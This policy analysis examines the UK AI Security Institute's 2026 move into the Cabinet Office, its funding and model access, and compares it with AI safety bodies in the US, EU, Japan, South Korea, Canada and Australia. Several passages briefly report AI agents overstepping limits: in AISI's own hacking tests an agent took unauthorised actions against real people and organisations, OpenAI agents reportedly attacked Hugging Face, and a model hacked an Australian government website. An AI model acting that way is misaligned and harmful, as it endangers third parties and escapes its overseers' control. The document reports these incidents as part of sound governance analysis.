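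The government wanted a stronger centre of government focused on the prime minister's priorities, and it thought technology belonged with the industries and services that used it. A press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, added that the Vaccine Taskforce had shown what an empowered unit could do when clearly accountable to the prime minister. Burnham therefore created an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser who had just been science minister.

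The Cabinet Office fact sheet presented the transfer of AISI, AI strategy and AI adoption as a way to deliver a "step change" in how the civil service used AI. It didn't claim that AISI would test models better from the Cabinet Office, or that DSIT had been a poor host. By October the emphasis had changed. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that Burnham had given him a cabinet seat because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe.

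The new reporting lines are complicated for a plan that promised clear accountability. Vallance chairs the Taskforce and reports to Burnham. Narayan leads the Taskforce, which also reports to Burnham and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant. The Taskforce is based with Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

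The two announcements, published two days apart, also described AISI's place in government differently. The fact sheet put AISI in the Cabinet Office, and the press release put it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. These may amount to the same thing, because the new office contains the core of the Cabinet Office. But the fact sheet also gave the lead on AI adoption to the Cabinet Office, while the press release gave it to the Taskforce. Neither named the official AISI's directors would report to.

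### The case against the break-up

*Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, which Dunlop wrote for the Institute for Government, argued that abolishing the department was a mistake. She saw DSIT as a rare new department that ministers had thought through. It had struggled at first to influence the rest of government, and taking on the Government Digital Service had made senior recruitment difficult. But it had just overcome these problems when Burnham dissolved it, and three departments would now have to work out their roles. She warned that such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

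Dunlop thought Burnham could simply have given DSIT the backing it lacked. She also doubted that a move to the centre would speed up the use of AI in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

Her argument is stronger for the safe use of AI inside departments than for model testing. The Government Digital Service now includes the government's incubator for AI, so the people who build AI tools for departments work in the culture department, while those who lead on adoption work in the Cabinet Office. A welfare official with a question about a language model could reasonably ask either group, or AISI. But AISI's testers need models, computers and security clearance, and the digital service supplies little of that.

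Dunlop described most of the changes as a return to the arrangements before 2023. AISI, however, had only ever belonged to DSIT, so its move to a new department was an experiment.

In 2025, parliamentarians questioned whether DSIT had the authority to change how other departments worked. A Cabinet Office body, being closer to the prime minister, may find it easier to make a department delay an unsafe system. But Burnham's announcements gave AISI no power to do so, and earlier Cabinet Office units depended on the prime minister's attention for most of their influence.

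Narayan's joint post in the Cabinet Office and BIST is Dunlop's clearest example of divided responsibility. Technology secretaries also had to weigh safety against growth, but they could settle the matter by moving money and staff within the department they ran. Narayan sits in cabinet but doesn't run a department, so he has to persuade whoever controls the budget.

### The first months in the Cabinet Office

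AISI had a serious accident less than a week after the government published its plans. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers had run one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovery, and AISI published its account on 4 August.

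The reorganisation didn't stop AISI from detecting the problem or admitting to it. Responding within an hour depends on the institute's own people and procedures, which a move on paper doesn't change. But the accident also shows that AISI's own work can cause harm, so someone outside the institute should be checking its precautions, and the supervisor in that role was changing in late July.

Other work may have suffered. The parliamentary committee that waited almost two months for a reply from AISI had written in July, during the move and the accident. Either could explain the delay, as could the summer holidays.

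In September, Leung announced that she would leave her full-time jobs at No 10 and AISI at the end of the month. The Cabinet Office gave personal circumstances as the reason, so her departure isn't evidence that the reorganisation drove people out. She became AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser later. Leung still linked AISI to the Taskforce, but she no longer spent part of each week in No 10.

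The next month, Narayan announced that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would lead a programme to strengthen cyber defences across government against AI-assisted hacking, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. Jarvis, Narayan and Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister in the culture department, would jointly lead the use of advanced AI to find weaknesses in government systems. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two pilot schemes had already used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 such weaknesses.

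Cyber security already had more than one minister before Burnham. Professional Security noted earlier in 2026 that Jarvis shared it with Lloyd, who was then in DSIT. AISI was in DSIT too, so one permanent secretary could settle a disagreement between Lloyd's officials and AISI's. Settling one now would take ministers from different departments.

The arrangement had its first real test in late November, when hackers forced some of the welfare ministry's services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped them. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked the ministry to commission an expert review of what had gone wrong, and the cabinet secretary to arrange a rapid check of every department's defences. No 10's statement assigned neither task to the three cyber ministers. They may well have been involved, but in the emergency Burnham turned to the department that ran the system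 and to the head of the civil service.

### Models that Washington can withhold

AISI can test a model only if the company shares it, and the most important companies are American. In April 2026 its access looked secure. Anthropic had decided that Mythos, a model with strong hacking capabilities, was too dangerous to release publicly, and AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

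Access became less certain later in the year. The US government temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

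Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cyber security. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before allies received the models, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. If so, the request would have applied to any foreign testing body, not just AISI.

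Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still saw enough models to follow the industry's biggest advances. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the refusal as Anthropic's second in a month.

De Zoete's defence is reasonable for general trends. If one company's model can break into a corporate network, a rival's model of similar strength probably can too. The defence is weaker for safeguards, because each company builds its own. Testing GPT-6 Astra is a poor way to find out whether a user could trick Mythos 5.1 into helping with an attack.

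On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called this a reversal of the White House ban and attributed it to Narayan's lobbying. But a Reuters report in The Indian Express noted that Narayan hadn't listed every model and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Testing Gemini is also weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

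Narayan didn't claim that the problem was over. He said that a country which relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Moving AISI to another department wouldn't change this, because the companies would still be American and their government could still ask them to wait. A host department close to the prime minister may help, because it can get a minister or the prime minister to raise a refusal in Washington, but DSIT's secretary of state could have done that too.

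British law could change the bargain slightly. Stuart Harvey, head of a data company, suggested in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain make transparency a condition of doing business there. A company might then have to choose between obeying British law and granting a request from its own government. It could also decide not to sell its newest model in Britain, which would protect British customers from that model without letting AISI examine it.

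Narayan's speech compared AISI with the factory inspectorate, which was created in 1833 with four inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Unlike those inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, AISI has no right to enter AI companies. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, complained that Narayan had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. Even the reporting of AI incidents was still under consideration.

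### More money, a warning and a cabinet committee

On 24 October the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to growing concern about AI after a series of incidents. News had emerged in September that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

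No 10 later said that the Budget had put £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. If that includes AISI's £120 million, AISI's share is 24%.

If the £120 million has to last four years, AISI will have £30 million a year. Assuming each new specialist costs £200,000 a year, including overheads, that would pay for 150 people, more than AISI's entire staff in May 2026. Computing would take some of the money, but AISI may still run short of qualified applicants before it runs short of funds. The new money also matters because the government and the department that promised in 2023 to maintain AISI's funding no longer exist.

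On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham, warning that AI might soon improve much faster. They said that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The two directors said they were highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI could outpace people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

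Burnham used the letter the next day, when he appeared before the committee of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He called for an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to take advantage of the technology's opportunities and manage it safely.

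AISI published its directors' warning to the prime minister within a day, which is unusual for a small unit, but Burnham had asked it to, and the warning supported what he wanted to say. Publishing a warning that a minister wanted to keep quiet would have been clearer evidence of AISI's independence. The letter also wasn't the only reason for the cabinet committee, because the attack on the welfare ministry had happened the week before.

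The committee, like AISI's place in the Cabinet Office, exists at the prime minister's discretion, so Burnham's successor could let it lapse without a vote in Parliament.

In early December AISI was still in the Cabinet Office. On 4 December Burnham attended a reception at Buckingham Palace where King Charles presented ten principles for AI, developed with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. They gave AISI no new duties or powers. The government had promised a national plan for cyber security on 9 December.

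### Three explanations for AISI's survival

AISI may have lasted because prime ministers backed it, because it had a secure place in a department, or because alarming events kept AI risk in the news. These explanations lead to different expectations at three points in AISI's history.

| Turning point | If prime ministers' backing mattered most | If the department mattered most | If events mattered most | What happened |
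|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak leaves, July 2024 | Decline, unless Starmer was as interested | Little change | Decline, if there were few serious incidents | AISI continued and later narrowed its remit |
| Burnham abolishes DSIT, July 2026 | Depends on Burnham's interest | Decline | Little change or growth | AISI moved to the Cabinet Office |
| Budget, October 2026 | Growth, if Burnham was interested | Little growth so soon after the move | Growth | AISI got another £120 million |

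The departmental explanation is strongest for 2024. Sunak had created AISI, announced it at his own summit and had its chair report to him, yet it carried on when he left. Over the next year, the technology secretary renamed it and set its priorities. DSIT's staff, budget and premises remained in place, so AISI could continue without anyone in No 10 having to defend it.

Other factors could also explain AISI's survival in 2024. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the most powerful models, so closing the government's only team of testers would have been awkward. AISI was also less than a year old and cheap for a government body. Carpenter and Lewis argued that politicians tolerate new bodies for a while to see whether they improve.

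AISI survived DSIT's abolition in July 2026 and got more money within about three months, which counts against the departmental explanation. A department may still have been useful earlier, when AISI was hiring and finding users. By 2026 the institute had a reputation and partners in the security agencies, so it could probably survive a move that would have destroyed it in 2023. Three months is also too short to see most of the damage from a reorganisation.

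The institute began as a taskforce that would not have existed without Sunak's backing. Prime ministerial backing is a weaker explanation for AISI's survival in July 2026, because Burnham's announcements that month were mostly about growth and better public services. In November he said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office. This suggests that AI risk was not yet one of his main concerns when he kept AISI in July, and that he began to champion the institute later.

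The argument from backing is also circular, like some of the World Bank ratings, if the £120 million is the main evidence that Burnham supported AISI. To avoid this, the argument would need evidence of his interest from before the decision, such as how often he met AISI's directors in August and September.

The explanation that events drove policy fits the autumn of 2026 best, when the money and the cabinet committee followed the summer's hacking incidents. But most of AISI's growth happened earlier. It had £360 million in government backing by May 2026, before those incidents, and the taskforce got its first £100 million in 2023, when the danger was still mainly a prediction. Events can explain those decisions only if every impressive new model counts as an event, and there has been one almost every month since AISI began.

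A prominent incident can also count against a safety body. In July 2026, AISI's own tests harmed or threatened real people, and a hostile minister could have used that to justify closing the institute. The effect of events on a safety body therefore depends partly on whether someone influential is willing to defend it, which leads back to the other two explanations.

None of the three gives much weight to the people who use AISI's results. The Home Office, the cyber security agency and the AI companies all had reasons to want the tests to continue, whoever was prime minister. Their support might explain why AISI outlasted both Sunak and DSIT. This explanation is hard to check because much of what AISI tells the security agencies is secret.

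### Evidence that would separate the explanations

AISI is best compared with other teams in DSIT. The other two parts of the taskforce stayed in the department as policy teams in November 2023. They shared AISI's origin and ministers, but incidents involving dangerous AI gave nobody a reason to expand them. The Central AI Risk Function was in the same department and worked amid the same alarming news, but it had no famous summit and no adviser in No 10.

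A researcher could look up the staff and budget of each team for every year from 2023 to 2026. If they all grew at about the same rate, DSIT's support or general enthusiasm for AI would be enough to explain AISI's growth. If AISI and the risk function both grew much faster than the policy teams, events would be the more likely cause. If only AISI grew, that would suggest prime ministerial backing or something particular to AISI, such as the quality of its staff. The comparison would be rough, because the teams did different jobs and probably changed their names and boundaries.

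The Treasury's papers would help explain the £120 million. Departments usually start preparing their requests months before a Budget. If the Cabinet Office asked for most of the money before the September reports about the Australian website, those reports can't have been the main reason for the request, though they may have helped it succeed. If the request doubled in October, that would be strong evidence that events influenced it.

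So far, a new prime minister, a new host department and a series of alarming incidents have all arrived within the same half-year, so their effects on AISI's budget are hard to separate. Future events may separate them more clearly than the archives can. A year without a serious AI incident, with Burnham still in office, would show how much the budget depends on the news. A new prime minister with little interest in AI would show how much it depends on backing from No 10, provided that AISI stayed in the Cabinet Office and no major incident occurred in the same months.

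Any such test should also check which models AISI still receives before release. If American companies stopped sharing their best models, AISI could keep its name, budget and office in Parliament Square while testing only older or weaker ones.

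## AI safety bodies in other governments

AISI has had only two hosts, both British departments, so its history doesn't show how it would have done inside a regulator or a scientific agency. The United States put its testers in a standards agency, and the European Union gave the work to the officials who enforce its AI law. Japan and South Korea used existing technology bodies, and Canada and Australia chose their industry ministries.

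### Testers inside a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Sunak announced the British one. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Companies follow most of these voluntarily, and NIST is not a regulator, so AI companies had less to fear from sharing a model with it than with an agency that could fine them. But the institute's director had no authority over other departments and was two levels below the cabinet, under the head of NIST, who was under the commerce secretary.

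The Commerce Department set up the institute under NIST's existing powers, without an act of Congress. A few days earlier, Biden had signed an executive order directing NIST to write guidance on testing AI. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) attributes the agency's AI work as a whole to congressional mandates, executive orders and federal policies. A congressional mandate of this kind requires NIST to study AI, but the commerce secretary can still decide which unit does so, under what name and for what purpose.

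Like AISI, the institute got access to models through agreements with companies. It signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and by the end of that year it had worked with AISI to test models from both companies before release. NIST (2026), a set of slides for the agency's advisory committee in March 2026, says that such agreements give testers privileged access before and after release, and that the company waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards. The two sides share the results confidentially, which makes companies more willing to cooperate but leaves outsiders with little information for judging the testing.

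The institute also found users inside government. It chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the departments of homeland security, energy and defence, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models at the point of purchase. That agreement could prove more valuable than the task force, because federal agencies already buy software every week, and American cities mostly kept new ideas that fitted into something they already did.

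### A new president and a new name

By January 2025 the institute had several of the features that Lewis found in short-lived agencies. The executive branch had created it without legislation, and the new president came from the other party, which also controlled both houses of Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left a few weeks later.

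The institute nevertheless survived. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department announced on 3 June 2025 that a Center for AI Standards and Innovation would replace it within NIST. NIST says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the center. He didn't need Congress's approval because Congress had never voted to create the institute.

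The centre's work has changed less than its name. It still makes voluntary agreements with AI companies and tests whether their models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with those of rival countries and looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones. Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The first of five focus areas in NIST's March slides was supporting AI adoption throughout the economy.

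The American centre had taken on the kind of promotional work that AISI gave up in 2023. If its testers found a serious fault in a popular American model, they would have to report it while their colleagues argued abroad that such models need little regulation.

The long title on NIST's page is the centre's third name in three years. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the order covers websites, reports and letters but not laws, and for now both terms have the same legal definition. The centre became CAISSI within two weeks. The change seems not to have affected its duties, though it must have taken some staff time that could have been spent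 on testing.

### Vacancies and a flat budget

The centre's leadership was less stable than its remit. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and left after three months. An official said Fall's appointment had been understood to be interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

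Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been the centre's acting director since July. Because he also has to run NIST, the centre has nobody senior whose only job is to argue for it.

The Burns case also shows how few candidates there are for director. AISI's chair sold his stake in Anthropic when he joined the British government, and ministers accepted that as enough. If the Post's report is right, the White House treated past employment as disqualifying in itself. A government that applies this rule to all the leading AI companies will exclude many of the people who know how their models work.

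Funding has been just as scarce. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the centre's funding at $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The Associated Press calculated in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that this was about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. NIST gives no headcount on the centre's page. At $200,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 50 people if the centre spent nothing on computing.

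NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists ways around the shortage, such as guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Congress in July that he wanted able people to come for "tours of duty". Short stays suit testing, because people fresh from industry know the latest methods, but are less suited to getting the government to act on the results, because someone who expects to leave in a year or two has little reason to learn how federal purchasing works.

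The Associated Press also reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. But NIST's list of publications includes an assessment of a Chinese model that came out on 14 August, and a guide to handling incidents that must be later than the September order because it uses the name CAISSI. Either the pause covered only some reports or it didn't last.

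The list does support a narrower complaint, that an American official deciding whether to buy an American model would learn less from the institute's published work than one considering a Chinese model. The models it names in assessments from 2025 and 2026 come from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, whereas in late 2024 the institute had published its joint tests of American models. The confidentiality in the institute's agreements may explain the change, or officials may prefer to publicise the faults of foreign models.

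### The bill to put the centre into law

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored H.R. 9363, a bill to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. The House science committee approved it on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that the vote was unanimous.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year. At the committee's meeting, Obernolte proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew what the centre would need. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Obernolte repeated that the true figure was probably close to $100 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre.

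Congress normally authorises a programme in one law, which often sets a spending limit, and provides the money through a separate appropriation. H.R. 9363 could therefore pass in full and still leave the centre with $10 million. After the committee's vote, the bill still needed approval from the full House, the Senate and the president, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

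Lewis's figures suggest that a law would be worth having, but one that only established the centre would have prevented little of what happened to it in 2025 and 2026. It would have stopped a commerce secretary from replacing the institute by announcement. The president's staff could still have objected to a director, the budget could have stayed flat, and officials could have stopped publishing. To keep officials publishing, Congress would have to require them by law to publish by a set date. The Office of Management and Budget missed its deadlines under the AI in Government Act, which suggests that somebody would also have to check that officials complied.

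### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026, a few days after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is a corporate lawyer who oversees the American intelligence agencies and once led the country's stock market regulator. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* adds that it will not work as an AI research laboratory.

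The Super Intelligence Force's main task is to write a report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the Force will review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and recommend improvements that agencies can make under existing powers. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

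The Force and CAISSI do different work. The Force's members include the vice president and the defence secretary, but it has no testers; CAISSI does, though none of its staff are of comparable rank. Clayton's three vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, so none of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which hosts CAISSI. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

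On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to the Reuters summary in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the three would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns was removed. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

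The Associated Press gave a slightly different account in November. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, so the exact arrangement is uncertain. If they are broadly right, the centre reports formally to Raman and Lutnick and informally to the White House, and neither line runs through Clayton, the president's chief coordinator on AI.

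Some critics fear the White House could soften findings that embarrass American companies. Others think a centre near the president would get more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a well-funded team can still have its reports held back. An informal reporting line makes it harder to detect when findings have been softened. When a British minister overrules an accounting officer, a written direction records the decision, but a phone call to an official about a draft report may leave no trace.

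Other parts of the government have since organised to work with the Force. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. Its jobs include coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and acting as the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors may have to notify the department's task force before they open an investigation, which would add a clearance step to cases against people who misuse AI.

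In early December, AI companies discussed the accord's next steps with the government. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that they had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They want an independent committee to judge their compliance with the accord and to meet by 31 January 2027, very close to when the Force's report is due. The companies are to assemble it themselves, so the country's main testing body may have no part in checking its most prominent safety agreement.

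Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress. The objection is fair but partly premature, because only the Force's recommendations need to outlast its 120-day task. If it proposes compulsory incident reporting, Congress will have to pass a law and some agency will have to receive, read and follow up the reports. CAISSI is an obvious candidate for that job but would probably need far more than $10 million.

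### Duties without a separate body

The European AI Office has the strongest legal powers of any body compared here, but it is not a separate legal entity. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created it by a decision of January 2024 within the directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology (DG CONNECT). The office is one of that department's directorates, and its head reports to the director-general, a career official who reports to a commissioner.

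The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots). The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require access to it, including the source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

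A company can break the law by refusing the Commission access to a model, while refusing AISI or CAISSI breaks at most an agreement. But the Commission's power applies mainly to models companies offer in the EU, so it is less useful for testing before release, which AISI and CAISSI have been able to do with the companies' consent. A company could also keep its newest model out of Europe for a few months.

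The AI Act requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice" to the Commission's power to organise itself. It also defines the office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore split the office between two departments, but it would still have to carry out every duty in the act. Those duties could be removed only by changing the law, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

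That arrangement makes the office relatively easy to reorganise but makes its work hard to abandon. It doesn't guarantee vigorous supervision, because the office could meet its duty to supervise with ten inspectors or a hundred, and could choose cases it expects to win. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them working on research, innovation and the spread of AI in industry. The same director is responsible for this work and for safety, so Brussels also faces the conflict between promoting AI and testing it.

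The office has kept its place in the Commission through one change of political leadership. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who championed the AI Act, resigned in September 2024, and Henna Virkkunen took over responsibility for AI when a new Commission started work that December. Closing the office would also have been awkward, because it was about to acquire new legal duties on fixed dates.

### Smaller institutes in four countries

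Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an arm's-length body of the economy ministry. Officials from several other ministries help steer it. The agency already had computer security specialists, a budget and premises, so the institute could start quickly without a law of its own. Japan's 2025 AI act deals with national strategy and the promotion of AI, and it created a headquarters led by the prime minister but did not establish the institute.

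Japan has changed prime minister twice since then, in October 2024 and October 2025, within the same ruling party. The institute kept its host and its name both times. In December 2025, the government of the second new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, adopted its first national plan for AI, which called for a large increase in the institute's staff, then about 30 people.

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, with a planned staff of about 30, at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory that the science ministry oversees. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose attention the new institute depended on, declared martial law, and he was out of office by the following April.

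The Korean institute carried on, and in December 2024, in the middle of the crisis, the legislature passed an AI framework act that gave it a legal basis. The act, in force since January 2026, says that the science minister "may" operate an AI safety research institute. This is a weak basis, because it removes any doubt that the ministry can spend money on the institute but would not make it illegal for a minister to close it. The laboratory may have mattered more than the act at the time, because its staff kept receiving salaries and instructions while politicians fought over who was president.

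Canada announced its institute in the same month as South Korea, with C$50 million over five years. The industry ministry runs it but does little of the research. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a charity that funds scientists, supports academics who propose their own. Spreading the work in this way gives the institute allies outside the ministry and makes use of Canada's strong universities. It also means that a minister who wants an urgent test of a new model has to ask another organisation to do it. (The institute's abbreviation is CAISI, the same as the American centre's second name.)

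When Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, a bill to regulate AI lapsed after more than two years there. Trudeau, whose government had founded the institute, resigned as prime minister that March. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first minister for AI two months after taking office. The institute, which relied on a budget commitment and a ministry, continued under Carney.

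Australia was the last of these governments to announce an institute, in November 2025. The institute was to start work in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million in funding. It has no legislation of its own. It advises ministers and regulators, who keep their existing powers. This avoids a dispute over responsibilities but leaves the institute dependent on them to act on its advice. The government had won an election six months before the announcement, so the founding documents contain nothing about how the institute would cope with a change of governing party.

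### What the choice of host can explain

The table compares the seven bodies. Most figures for the four smaller institutes date from their launch or from late 2025.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Reporting line | Budget and staff | Last change of leader or ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No law of its own; a bill passed committee in June 2026 | Head of NIST, then commerce secretary; informally, the White House | $10 million in 2026 | New president in 2025: kept its host, lost "safety" from its name |
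| EU: AI Office | DG CONNECT, in the European Commission | Commission decision; duties in the AI Act | Director-general, then commissioner | More than 125 staff in 2025 | New commissioner in 2024: no move |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No law of its own | Host agency and economy ministry, with other ministries steering | About 30 staff in 2025, with growth planned | New prime minister in 2025: staff to increase |
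| South Korea | State-funded electronics laboratory | A law says the minister "may" operate it | Host laboratory, then science ministry | About 30 staff planned | New president in 2025: no move |
| Canada | Industry ministry | No law of its own | Minister for AI | C$50 million over five years | New prime minister in 2025: no move |
| Australia | Industry ministry | No law of its own | Industry minister | A$29.9 million | None since it was founded |
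| Britain: AISI | Cabinet Office | No law of its own | Minister for AI | Another £120 million in 2026; more than 100 technical experts | New prime minister in 2026: moved from DSIT |

All seven bodies still existed after their last recorded change. This rules out a very high risk of closure, but it isn't enough evidence to tell a safe host from a moderately dangerous one. Together, the bodies have been through at least eight changes of national leader or commissioner. If each change carried a 10% risk of closure, all seven would survive 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With a 30% risk, they would all survive about 6% of the time.

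The effect of legal footing is equally hard to assess. The British and American bodies both had "safety" removed from their names in 2025, and neither has a law of its own. But Japan's and Canada's institutes also lack one, and they kept their names and remits under new leaders. The political mood in Washington and London explains the changes at least as well as the missing laws do. Only the EU has written detailed duties into legislation, and these have bound the Commission too briefly to show how a hostile Commission would respond to them.

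Comparing the bodies by their official host can also mislead. The American centre has officially had the same host since 2023, while AISI moved to the centre of government in 2026, but in practice both seem to have moved closer to their head of government that year. A researcher who grouped the bodies by their place on an organisation chart would separate the two and might attribute differences to the host that have other causes.

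One such cause is money, since Britain's AISI has had about eight times the budget of the American centre, CAISI. Another is where the AI companies are. CAISI deals with companies in its own country, so it may see a new model before AISI does, despite its smaller budget. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have even less influence than Britain over the leading American companies, whichever ministry their testers belong to.

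Changes within one body are more informative, because much else about it stays the same. A researcher could compare NIST's publications from before and after October 2026, when the White House reportedly took a closer interest in CAISI. If assessments of American models became rarer or slower to appear, that would support the critics, as long as companies were still sharing as many models as before. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026. If it published its requests to companies and the dates of their replies, a researcher could compare how quickly companies answered in the year before and the year after.

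## Options for placing an AI safety programme in a department

A government can put an AI safety programme at the centre of government, in a line department, in a technical or standards agency, or in a separate body with its own act of Parliament. The choice mainly affects the people who test models, because a welfare department, for example, has to use AI safely wherever the testers are based.

Each of the four hosts has advocates in print. In July 2026 Burnham's government argued for a unit at the centre that answers clearly to the prime minister, and Dunlop, of the Institute for Government, replied that Burnham should have strengthened the technology department instead. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* proposed making AISI an independent, technical arm's-length body without regulatory powers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants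 a law to create a single independent body that oversees AI companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The entries in the table draw on these proposals, Treasury rules and the history of earlier bodies, and some are matters of judgement.

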